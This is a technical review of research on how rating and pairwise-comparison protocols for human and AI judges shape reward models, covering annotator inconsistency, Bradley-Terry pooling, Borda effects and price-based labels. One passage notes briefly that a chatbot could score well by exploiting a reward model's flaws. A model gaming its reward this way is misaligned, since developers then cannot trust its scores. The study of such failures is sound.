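Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice. The 673 pairs of ratings are people's scores for two similar requests, and they come from only seven pairs of requests. One researcher decided which requests meant the same thing, and considered one request more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs, so different scores there could be reasonable. In the three pairs the researcher considered equivalent, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override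 a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. But people rated the first request 15 points higher on average, which suggests they didn't see the two as equivalent.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or child harm, the team calculated

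$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings on the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the person's ratings}}$$

An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme can score as high on this measure as one who answers at random. Rating nearly everything on a harmful theme close to 100 produces a low score, which counts as consistent. That may be why the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

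The simulation behind the 18.6% drew five people at a time and labelled a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline requests, so a small change in the panel could easily flip the majority. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Seventeen flips would be 11% of the 150 requests, and the two counts together would be 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

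### Random error or no opinion?

The idea of non-attitudes, answers with no opinion behind them, comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot. Four looked like careless answers, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. The last was a real but unsettled view.

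The classification depends on the researchers' opinion of what people could plausibly care about. They labeled all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't imagine a real preference about them. That label is reasonable for a greeting rated 10, 50 and 100, but the ratings alone don't prove it is correct.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that richer statistical models of annotator error aren't enough to deal with inconsistent answers. They accept that some models can give each annotator a separate error rate and each item a separate difficulty, then estimate the underlying values. But they argue that different problems need different remedies. Developers should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, rewrite a question whose wording drives the answer, and keep a weak but real preference. Inconsistent annotators were also more lenient about harm, so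 their errors don't cancel out.

The point about leniency is the weaker one, because an error model can also estimate how lenient each annotator is, and the measure of inconsistency may itself have produced the pattern. The point about remedies is stronger, because a person with no opinion and a person torn between two considerations might both choose A half the time, and no model could distinguish them using only those choices. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories have the same problem. Distinguishing such people requires more evidence, such as their answers to a reworded question. An "unsure" button would also help, since annotators can use "equal" to mean either that two answers are equally good or that they have no idea.

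### What a win or a loss leaves out

Reducing ratings to a win and a loss treats scores of 51 and 50 the same as scores of 95 and 5. This discards the strength of the preference, which appears to predict whether people will repeat it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their weak ones.

Keeping a third class for ties requires a cut-off for the gap between ratings, and the right cut-off depends on whether people hear or read the answers. When people in Broukhim and colleagues' study picked a winner, their ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 27.9 points if they had heard the answers and 41.7 if they had read them. The winner's median lead was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers, so a rule that treats leads of 20 points or less as ties would discard about half of the listeners' stated preferences and fewer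 of the readers'.

Ratings also make it easier to correct for the order of the answers. If the second answer tends to score a few points higher, an analyst can subtract those points from its rating. If the record contains only a winner, the analyst can't tell which close comparisons depended on the order.

### Language models as respondents

Yagubyan (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, having two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair, probably in part because the order of the answers varied between trials. The models often picked winners even though their separate scores for the answers were nearly equal, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

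In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. Excluding those answers brought the models' stated rankings of values closer to their forced choices in moral dilemmas. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation between stated rankings and choices fell to around zero or below for many models.

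These experiments are not evidence about people, because a language model's answers can vary when it samples words at random, and it may have learned in training to say "depends".

### How much could random error explain?

If people make the same choice 68% of the time when they repeat a comparison, and choices derived from their ratings are equally repeatable, then two protocols that measure the same preference would produce different winners 32% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the two protocols produced different winners for 34% of the pairs that had a winner under both.

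The match is less impressive than it looks, because Bansal and colleagues combined three people's answers under each protocol, which removes some of the error. A 68% repeat rate is expected if each answer has an 80% chance of matching a fixed preference. A majority of three such answers would match it about 90% of the time, and two panels of three would disagree on about 19% of pairs. On that calculation, random error explains a little over half of the reversals. The true share could be higher, because both responses came from the same small model and were hard to tell apart, or lower, because switches to "about the same" count as failures in the 68% rate.

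Error could also explain many of the changed verdicts among Song and colleagues' translators, but nobody measured how often those translators would have repeated their own verdicts. In HelpSteer2-Preference, ratings and preferences matched closely, but people gave both in one sitting, so the match is little evidence of whether they would give the same ratings or preferences a week later.

As with gambles, reversals that mostly favored one kind of answer would be hard to explain by random error alone. Studies of AI outputs would need to report whether answers that win under ratings but lose in comparisons tend to be, for example, longer or less accurate. They would also need to have the same people judge the same outputs twice under each protocol, several days apart, with and without the option of a tie. None of the studies of AI outputs described so far did this.

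A basic check on repeat reliability is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between, and having each person repeat at least 15 to 20 items. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250.

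## Does the protocol change which model is trained or judged best?

Disagreement over single answers matters less to a developer if both protocols lead to the same finished model. Bansal and colleagues tested whether they do by training one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that Alpaca-7B had written to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, either by comparing the two answers or by rating each one alone. A tie counted as half a win.

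When people compared answers, a random answer from the 64 beat DaVinci-003's answer 33.9% of the time. The win rate rose to 39.2% when a reward model trained on ratings picked the answer, and to 45.1% when one trained on comparisons picked it. When people rated answers instead, the reward model trained on comparisons had no advantage.

| How people judged the picks | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
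|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

A developer would conclude that comparisons make much better training data if they evaluated by comparison, but would see no reason to pay for comparisons if they evaluated by rating.

The difference could partly be luck. The gap under comparison is 5.9 points, and its margin of error would be about 6 points if each win rate came from 553 independent wins and losses. But the pattern appeared again when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, and when the team built the reward models from a different language model. It was much weaker when they retrained Alpaca-7B on the picks. The version trained on comparison-based picks led by 1.3 points under comparison and trailed by 1.0 under rating.

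GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied all the training labels, because human labels were too expensive to collect on that scale. It is therefore unsurprising that a reward model trained on its ratings picks answers it rates highly. The human results are more informative because training used no human judgments. They suggest that people and GPT-3.5-Turbo change their judgments in similar ways when they switch from rating to comparing.

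The training formula doesn't explain the pattern. When the team converted the ratings into winners and losers and used the same formula for both datasets, the model trained on comparisons still did better when judged by comparison (47.3% to 45%) and worse when judged by rating (42% to 46%). But the datasets differed in other ways. The team spent $600 on 46,500 comparisons and $150 on 24,600 ratings, and converting the ratings meant discarding the 57% of pairs that tied. All the models are also years out of date, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current ones.

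### The same annotators, two kinds of training data

Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference to allow a fairer test. They trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same prompts and responses, and tested each one on RewardBench. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A reward model is correct when it gives the chosen response the higher score.

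| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, grade subtracted inside the formula (Llama 2's version) | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by the grade | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then the multiplied loss | 93.7 |
| The same, plus extrapolation | 94.1 |

Extrapolation means moving the model's weights further in the direction the second round of training moved them. The team tried 28 step sizes, so if they picked one by its benchmark score, some of the last 0.4 points may be luck.

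Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data doesn't matter much, provided that training uses everything the annotators recorded. The close scores for ratings and graded comparisons support this, since the margin of error on a score of 93 is nearly a point. The differences are larger in individual categories than in the average score. Winner-only training scored lower than regression on safety (90.5 vs. 94.6) and difficult chat questions (80.3 vs. 84.2) but higher on reasoning (97.9 vs. 95.8), so it could have ranked first on a benchmark with more mathematics and code.

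RewardBench also consists entirely of pairs. It checks whether a reward model puts two responses in the right order, but not whether the gap between their scores is the right size, which matters for reinforcement learning. Models trained on ratings did just as well as those trained on pairs, which counts in favor of ratings because a test like this should suit models trained on pairs. But these annotators had rated both responses side by side before comparing them, and ratings of responses seen alone might have done worse. Wang and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, that Bradley-Terry models trained on winners derived from the ratings were weaker in early experiments.

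They went on to train chatbots, but only with their best reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how the choice of data affects a finished chatbot. It does show that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can matter a lot. The starting model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge. Training with the same reward model raised the score to 58.6 with one algorithm and to 85.0 with another.

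### Does a more accurate reward produce a better agent?

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, followed the process to the end in ten simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk or a car change lanes. Each task has a true reward that the computer can calculate. The team used it to simulate six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two stretches of behavior
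- demonstrations of expert behavior
- corrections of a flawed attempt
- descriptions, which give a value to a whole cluster of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such clusters

Researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained an agent on each reward model. In every task, at least one other kind matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two kinds based on clusters usually worked best, although demonstrations did better for a swimming robot.

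All the feedback came from the same true reward, so procedure invariance held by design, but the agents still differed. Different kinds of feedback can therefore produce different agents even when they express the same preference, because they carry different information and suit different training methods. The experiment involved no people or language models, so its ranking of the six kinds of feedback may not apply to chatbots.

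More generally, the accuracy of a learned reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent trained on it performed. Agents controlling a four-legged robot performed badly even though their learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, while some agents controlling a humanoid robot came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly. If language models behave similarly, a reward model that leads by a point or two on RewardBench may not produce a better chatbot.

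### One set of answers, two ways to train

Much of the newer research keeps the annotators' question fixed and varies what happens to the answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when a developer who already has ratings should train on the differences between them. They write a rating of answer *a* to prompt *x* as

$$r(x,a)=f(x,a)+b(x)+\text{noise}$$

where *f* is the part worth learning and *b* is a shift that affects every answer to the same prompt. Annotators might, for instance, give low ratings to everything about tax law because the subject bores them. Subtracting one answer's rating from another's removes *b*:

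$$r(x,a)-r(x,a')=f(x,a)-f(x,a')+\text{noise}$$

A reward model trained on single ratings estimates *f* less accurately if it can't account for *b*. But the difference between two ratings has twice the noise variance of a single rating. Lee and colleagues prove that for linear reward models, neither method is always better. Differences are better when the shifts are large, and single ratings can be better when the shifts are small and answers to the same prompt have similar features.

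This may be why experiments have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues cite some studies in which training on pairs improved mathematical reasoning and judgments of speech quality, and others, including one on Atari games, in which it had no consistent advantage.

Results also differ on whether a reward model should evaluate two outputs together or separately. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates driving scenes, a model that evaluated two images together predicted 95% of preferences in the test set, more than one that scored them separately. For text, Wang and colleagues found that separate scoring worked better, and models that evaluated both responses together scored 90.0 or lower.

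*Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, notes that scoring *G* outputs one at a time takes *G* judgments, while comparing every pair takes *G*(*G* − 1)/2, so 16 outputs need 16 scores or 120 comparisons. It therefore uses single scores as the reward but trains the scoring model partly on pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about a commercial chatbot system, trains a single-score model and a pairwise model on the same preferences. The single-score model guides reinforcement learning, and both models then evaluate the result, which makes it harder for a chatbot to score well by exploiting one model's flaws. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports broad gains from adding a round of training on pairwise wins after a round on single scores, but the added round also used new data, so the gains may not come from the pairs.

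### Ratings of stories and a question about their authors

The protocol can also affect which finished system is judged best. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested this with stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The sizes, from smallest to largest, are ada, babbage, curie and davinci. Ninety people each read five stories by every writer, without knowing which writers were human. They then estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another and rated a single story by each writer from 1 to 5.

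Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each model to beat the next smaller one, humans to beat ada, and humans and davinci to be equal. An asterisk in the table marks statistical significance at the 10% level or stricter.

| Is this writer better? | Expected | Average chance stated | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada than humans | No | 42%* | −0.82* |
| babbage than ada | Yes | 69%* | +0.64* |
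| curie than babbage | Yes | 63%* | +0.32 |
| davinci than curie | Yes | 58%* | +0.24 |
| humans than davinci | Equal | 54% | −0.39* |

The question about writers produced all five expected results, while the ratings produced two. The ratings also placed curie above babbage and davinci above curie, but these differences were too small to be significant. The ratings contradicted expectations only by placing davinci above humans.

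That expectation was the weakest of the five. It came from an earlier study in which people couldn't tell davinci's writing from a human's, but people who can't tell who wrote two stories may still like one more. The earlier study also used an older version of davinci. And Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had cut the human stories to at most the length of the longest machine-written story for the same prompt, which may have removed some endings. So people may really have preferred davinci's stories. Expecting a tie also favors imprecise methods, because a method that can't detect a difference will seem to confirm the tie.

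The two protocols also used different amounts of evidence. People read five stories by each writer before estimating the chances, but they rated only one. If most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between stories, averaging five would cut the random error by more than half, and both of the small differences might have become significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that their tests had almost perfect statistical power, even at the 0.1% level, to detect differences of the size they observed. That can't be true of the two nonsignificant results, because a test almost certain to detect a difference that large would have found it significant.

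The wording of the question about writers may also have favored the expected order. All three questions about neighboring sizes asked whether the larger model was better, so anyone reluctant to answer below 50% would have supported that order. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found this reluctance among some participants in a companion experiment on images. After they excluded people whose answers to a question and its reverse added up to more than 110%, reversing the question made no significant difference. The story experiment had no such check.

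Asking about whole systems is still sensible, because it lets people decide how much an occasional terrible story should count. But this experiment doesn't show that ratings fail to capture what people prefer, because the participants didn't rate all 25 stories.

### More reliable and easier to mislead

Comparisons often pick up differences that ratings miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes an AI judge that used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, so two responses tied 67% of the time. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the responses directly nearly always produced a winner and led to better choices.

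But comparisons also pick up some irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers an AI judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Across four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families, the rewritten answer then won about 35% of comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewritten answer overtook the other in only 9% of cases.

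A low rate of reversals doesn't prove that the scores were accurate, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never reverse. One judge's scores ranked GPT-4 in the bottom three of six models, below much weaker ones. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite to show how many verdicts would change after any rewording.

Comparisons can be more reliable than separate ratings but also more easily skewed by style, because they reduce random error without reducing bias. Suppose Lively's confident style adds 0.3 points to its appeal under both protocols, and each separate rating has a random error of 1 point because the annotator's standard drifts from one answer to the next. In a comparison, most of that drift affects both answers equally and cancels out, leaving a random error of 0.3 points in the difference. The table shows how often Plain comes out ahead.

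| Plain's true lead in accuracy | Plain wins the comparison | Plain gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% |
| 0.2 points | 37% | 47% |
| 1 point | 99% | 69% |

If Plain is much more accurate, comparison is clearly the better method. If the two are about equally accurate, style consistently determines which one wins the comparison. With no difference in accuracy, a repeated comparison gives the same winner 73% of the time, while repeated ratings do so 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Style affects the ratings less here only because noise hides its effect. Averaging many ratings would remove the noise but not Lively's 0.3-point advantage from style, so Lively would win under both protocols.

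But noise can't fully explain the AI judges' results. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed three formatting rules, which software could check. When both answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the judges gave them tied scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. The team then made the rule-breaking answers sound more confident. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when an answer broke only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate. If style had counted equally in both tasks, a broken rule that lowered an answer's score should also have decided the comparison. Style therefore seems to have influenced these judges more when they compared answers than when they scored them.

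That shift in attribute weights may not apply to people. Hsee's work on joint evaluation suggests that seeing two answers side by side can help people notice an error they would otherwise miss. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the responses that people preferred in comparisons averaged 49.5 words, the same as those they rejected. The responses were all fairly short, so this doesn't rule out a preference for longer answers when one is several times as long as the other.

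## What goes wrong when answers from different protocols are pooled?

Training sets and leaderboards combine answers from many people, and sometimes answers to different questions. Problems can arise even with three people and one protocol. Suppose three annotators rate outputs A and B from 0 to 100.

| Annotator | A | B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
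| Second | 60 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 55 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 68.3 | 55.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A has the higher average rating, but two of the three annotators prefer B. The last two columns show each person's answers rescaled so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1, a common correction for differences in how people use the scale. After this correction, B has the higher average.

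Averaging raw ratings assumes a point means the same to everyone, so one annotator's 50-point preference outweighs two opposing 5-point preferences. A majority vote assumes every preference should count equally, however strong it is. Rescaling each annotator's ratings to run from 0 to 1 assumes the gap between the best and worst output matters equally to each person. With only two outputs, rescaling turns every preference into a 1-point difference and gives the same result as a majority vote.

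With more outputs, the two can differ. If all three annotators also give a useless output C a 0, the rescaled averages become 0.95 for A and 0.81 for B. A again has the higher average, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

### When can ratings be averaged across people?

Economists call the value a person places on an outcome its utility. We can't infer the unit or zero point of a person's utilities from their choices, so we can multiply all of those utilities by ten without changing what the person would choose. But the unit matters when we average across people. If the first annotator had used only a tenth of the scale, rating A at 9 and B at 4, the group averages would be 41.3 for A and 43.0 for B, and B would win.

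Boutilier (2003) examined when averaging across people leads to sensible decisions. Drawing on that work, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that ratings can be averaged across people if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives those two outcomes the same values. A shared scale from 0 to 100 doesn't guarantee this, because one annotator may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100.

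Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also doubt that z-scores solve the problem. An analyst calculates z-scores by subtracting each person's average rating from their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that ratings may not follow a normal distribution. A more basic objection is that z-scores give everyone's ratings the same spread, whether or not people care equally about the outputs.

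They think translation might meet the condition, since annotators can see a correct and an incorrect reference translation. Stories and conversations can't, because they have no single best version. Even in translation, the references only establish which outcomes are best and worst. No rating can show that the difference between them matters equally to everyone, so treating it as equal is partly a decision about fairness. Health economists make a similar decision when they give full health a value of 1 for everybody.

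The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If everyone rates the same outputs, differences in zero point cancel out and averaging needs only a common unit. In most pooled datasets, however, different people rate different outputs, so a lenient group raises the scores of the outputs it rates.

### Ratings stretch to fit the batch

People also use a rating scale differently when the selection of outputs changes. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started from a test in which 304 listeners had rated speech from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesizers and a few human speakers, on a five-point scale. New listeners then rated only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources.

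In the original test, no clip from the top 11 sources received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The average for one synthesizer fell by 1.28 points, and the largest drops in the other three tests were between 0.89 and 1.11 points. Some of this may be luck, because sources that reached the top group through generous ratings would tend to score lower in any second test. But each source originally had about 300 ratings, so luck can explain only a small part of such a large drop. Listeners still gave high grades more often than low ones, so they were still judging absolute quality to some extent.

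The narrower test was better at separating good sources. When listeners heard only the top 11, 25 of the 55 pairs differed significantly, compared with two in the original test. Rating similar outputs together can therefore make their order clearer but their scores harder to compare with those from another batch. The synthesizer Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that stronger competition contributed to the decline, although the listeners, sentences and other details also changed.

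Suppose a developer pools ratings of weak chatbots with ratings of strong ones, and equally good answers get a 4.5 in the first batch and a 3.5 in the second. A reward model trained on both could learn to penalize features typical of the strong chatbots' answers. Subtracting each batch's average doesn't solve this, because it treats the two batches as equally good on average.

### What Bradley-Terry recovers when its assumptions fail

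Comparisons avoid shifting standards, but pooling them can break the Bradley-Terry rule that odds multiply, even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three outputs A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities.

Training still produces the closest-fitting scores, with more weight on the pairs that annotators compared often. Pukdee and colleagues derive this by writing the average training loss as

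$$L = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

where *C* and *Z* are constants, *p* is the actual probability that one output beats the other, and *p̂* is the probability implied by the scores. *D*_KL measures how far apart the two probabilities are, and the average weights each pair by its share of the dataset.

In the circular example, the ranking depends on how often annotators compare each pair, even though their opinions stay the same. If they compare every pair equally often, all three outputs get the same score. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A comes first, C second and B last. If they compare B with C ten times as often instead, B comes first, A second and C last.

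More data can't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two datasets designed to have the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, one that the model could represent and one that it couldn't. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first dataset, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. The learned scores approached the same values in both, so scores that stabilize with more data aren't evidence that the model fits.

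Even when the Bradley-Terry model fits, the gap between two answers' scores doesn't measure how much the difference between them matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, contrast a pair of answers that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake with a pair in which one answer gives dangerous health advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better answer in both cases, so Bradley-Terry would assign both pairs similar gaps. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so the reward model has to use other pairs to estimate how often the better answer would win.

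### Pooled comparisons work like an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is each output's average chance of beating the others.

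Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, the average win rate that the model predicts for each output must equal the observed one, since otherwise raising or lowering that output's score would improve the fit:

$$\text{Borda}(a)=\operatorname*{average}_{b\neq a}\,P(a\succ b)=\operatorname*{average}_{b\neq a}\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)$$

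The right-hand side rises with *r_a*, so an output with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from seeing this information and the other 20% gain 10. Including it adds 1.2 points on average, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out. If the reward were instead fitted by regression to accurate ratings of utility, the chatbot would learn to include it.

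A Borda count and an average of people's utilities produce the same order if differences between people act like random noise that is equally large for every output. The orders can differ when people disagree more about some outputs than others. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an output with that output's rank among the alternatives, so a life-changing benefit may count no more than a moderate one. This can also be a safeguard, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators can sometimes get a result they prefer from a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and they can gain influence over an average by exaggerating them.

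Borda counts also depend on which other outputs are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the Plain answer about leap years to the Lively one. The developer then adds a copy of Lively with a typo. Everyone prefers the original Lively to the copy, and 60% prefer Plain to the copy. Plain's average win rate is still 60%, but Lively's rises to 70%, the average of 40% and 100%, so Lively now ranks first.

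Some developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. Plain beats both versions of Lively, so it would rank first under Copeland. The same votes can favor Plain or Lively depending on whether developers take this step, which looks like routine data cleaning.

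Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, used descriptions of Paris to test how near-copies of answers affect a reward model. An OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest. Giving less weight to descriptions that closely resembled others kept the scores for all three topics roughly unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

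Pooling can also hide how strongly people disagree. An even split between two answers might mean that nobody cares or that two groups care intensely in opposite directions. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, but two can under certain conditions. A developer can make use of the second comparison only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person.

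### Would prices solve the problem?

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the model a developer prefers if it learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model answers a medical question better and the other writes a better email. Two developers who agree on which answers are better will label every comparison identically, even if one cares more about the medical question and the other cares more about the email. A method trained on those labels must therefore give both developers the same model, although they prefer different ones.

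This problem would remain even if all annotators agreed, because it concerns how one person weighs different prompts. But some kinds of comparison are still adequate. A developer could also ask which of two improvements matters more, or which of two whole models is better, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky did with story writers.

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask for prices. Five people looked at pairs of answers and stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The team collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and the labelers reported that they took about 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. The reward model then learns scores whose differences match the prices, by minimizing

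$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

where *w_i* is the price for moving from answer *y_i* to answer *y_i′*. With enough accurate prices, this method always selects the preferred model. In the experiments, the team applied the same idea to direct preference optimization.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favored the model the labeler preferred | 83.3% | 90.3% |
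| Favored the preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Favored the preferred answer, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Favored the preferred answer, differences mainly of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Won against GPT-4 on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row reports the most direct test. Labelers judged answers to three prompts, then said which they preferred of two models that differed only on those prompts. The two training methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases, and prices did much better in those. But people who have just priced three improvements can add up the prices to choose a model. The team had also piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage of prices.

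In the next three rows, training on prices hardly changed how often the model favored the preferred answer overall. The model did better on pairs that labelers considered important and worse on differences of style, as intended. The Arena Hard result is weaker evidence because the difference of 2.1 points is smaller than the margin of error, which would be about 2.7 points if the contests on the benchmark's 500 prompts were independent.

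The prices people state for gambles often contradict their choices, mostly because people overprice long shots. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers picked the better answer first and then priced its improvement over the other, so a price could never contradict a choice. Any distortion would instead affect the size of the prices, which the method relies on. Labelers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and only one person priced each pair in the training data.

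Adding up what people would pay can also give too much weight to those with higher incomes, because a dollar may matter less to them. Whitfill and Slocum assume that $5 is always worth five times as much as $1. That is reasonable for one person and small sums, but a dollar can still be worth more to one person than to another. Suppose a banker would pay $10 to get Lively instead of Plain, while two students would each pay $3 to get Plain. The total favors Lively, $10 to $6. But if a dollar matters three times as much to each student as to the banker, the students' $6 is equivalent to $18 of the banker's money, and Plain should win.

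Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's prices by their standard deviation. This removes differences due to income, but also real differences in how much people care, just as rescaling did for the three annotators. It would also shrink all the prices of a labeler who happened to get more pairs with serious errors. The final dataset also mixes protocols, because some labelers gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of dollar amounts.

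### Weights that nobody chose

When a developer averages scores from two protocols, the protocol with the wider spread of scores has more influence on the result. Suppose annotators using a slider rate a plain answer 70 and a lively one 40, while annotators using another protocol with the same 0–100 range rate them 52 and 60. The averages are 61 and 50, so the plain answer wins, as it did on the slider, perhaps only because the second group stayed near the middle of the scale.

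Graded comparisons have the same problem. If a developer multiplies each pair's loss by its grade, as Wang and colleagues proposed, a typical coding pair in HelpSteer3-Preference would count about twice as much as a multilingual pair with a grade of 1. A difference in how two groups of annotators use the grades could therefore give code more influence on the reward model.

Comparisons have no rating scale, but annotators' random error affects the result in a similar way. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that the standard Bradley-Terry model assumes all annotators are equally noisy, although some variants estimate each person's precision. Suppose experts choose the better of two answers 88% of the time and less careful annotators do so 62% of the time. The standard model estimates a gap between the answers' scores of 2.0 for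 the experts, 0.5 for the others and 1.1 for an equal mixture. Hiring more of one group therefore changes the estimated gap even if both groups value the answers identically.

Deleting ties changes the mixture again, because some protocols produce more ties than others. *TODO* (2024) found ties in 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, and in 29.4% of a set of Chatbot Arena conversations. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignored the ties that made up 26.3% of the human annotations in one dataset. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converted several datasets into the share of annotators who preferred each answer, then discarded evenly split pairs.

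Suppose a developer collects 1,000 judgments under each of three protocols, and ties occur at the rates found in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. After deleting ties, the developer has 592 judgments from ratings, 691 from comparisons that allow ties, and all 1,000 from forced choices. Forced choices then make up 44% of the data instead of a third. Ties are also more common on easy and objective questions, so deleting them gives other questions more weight.

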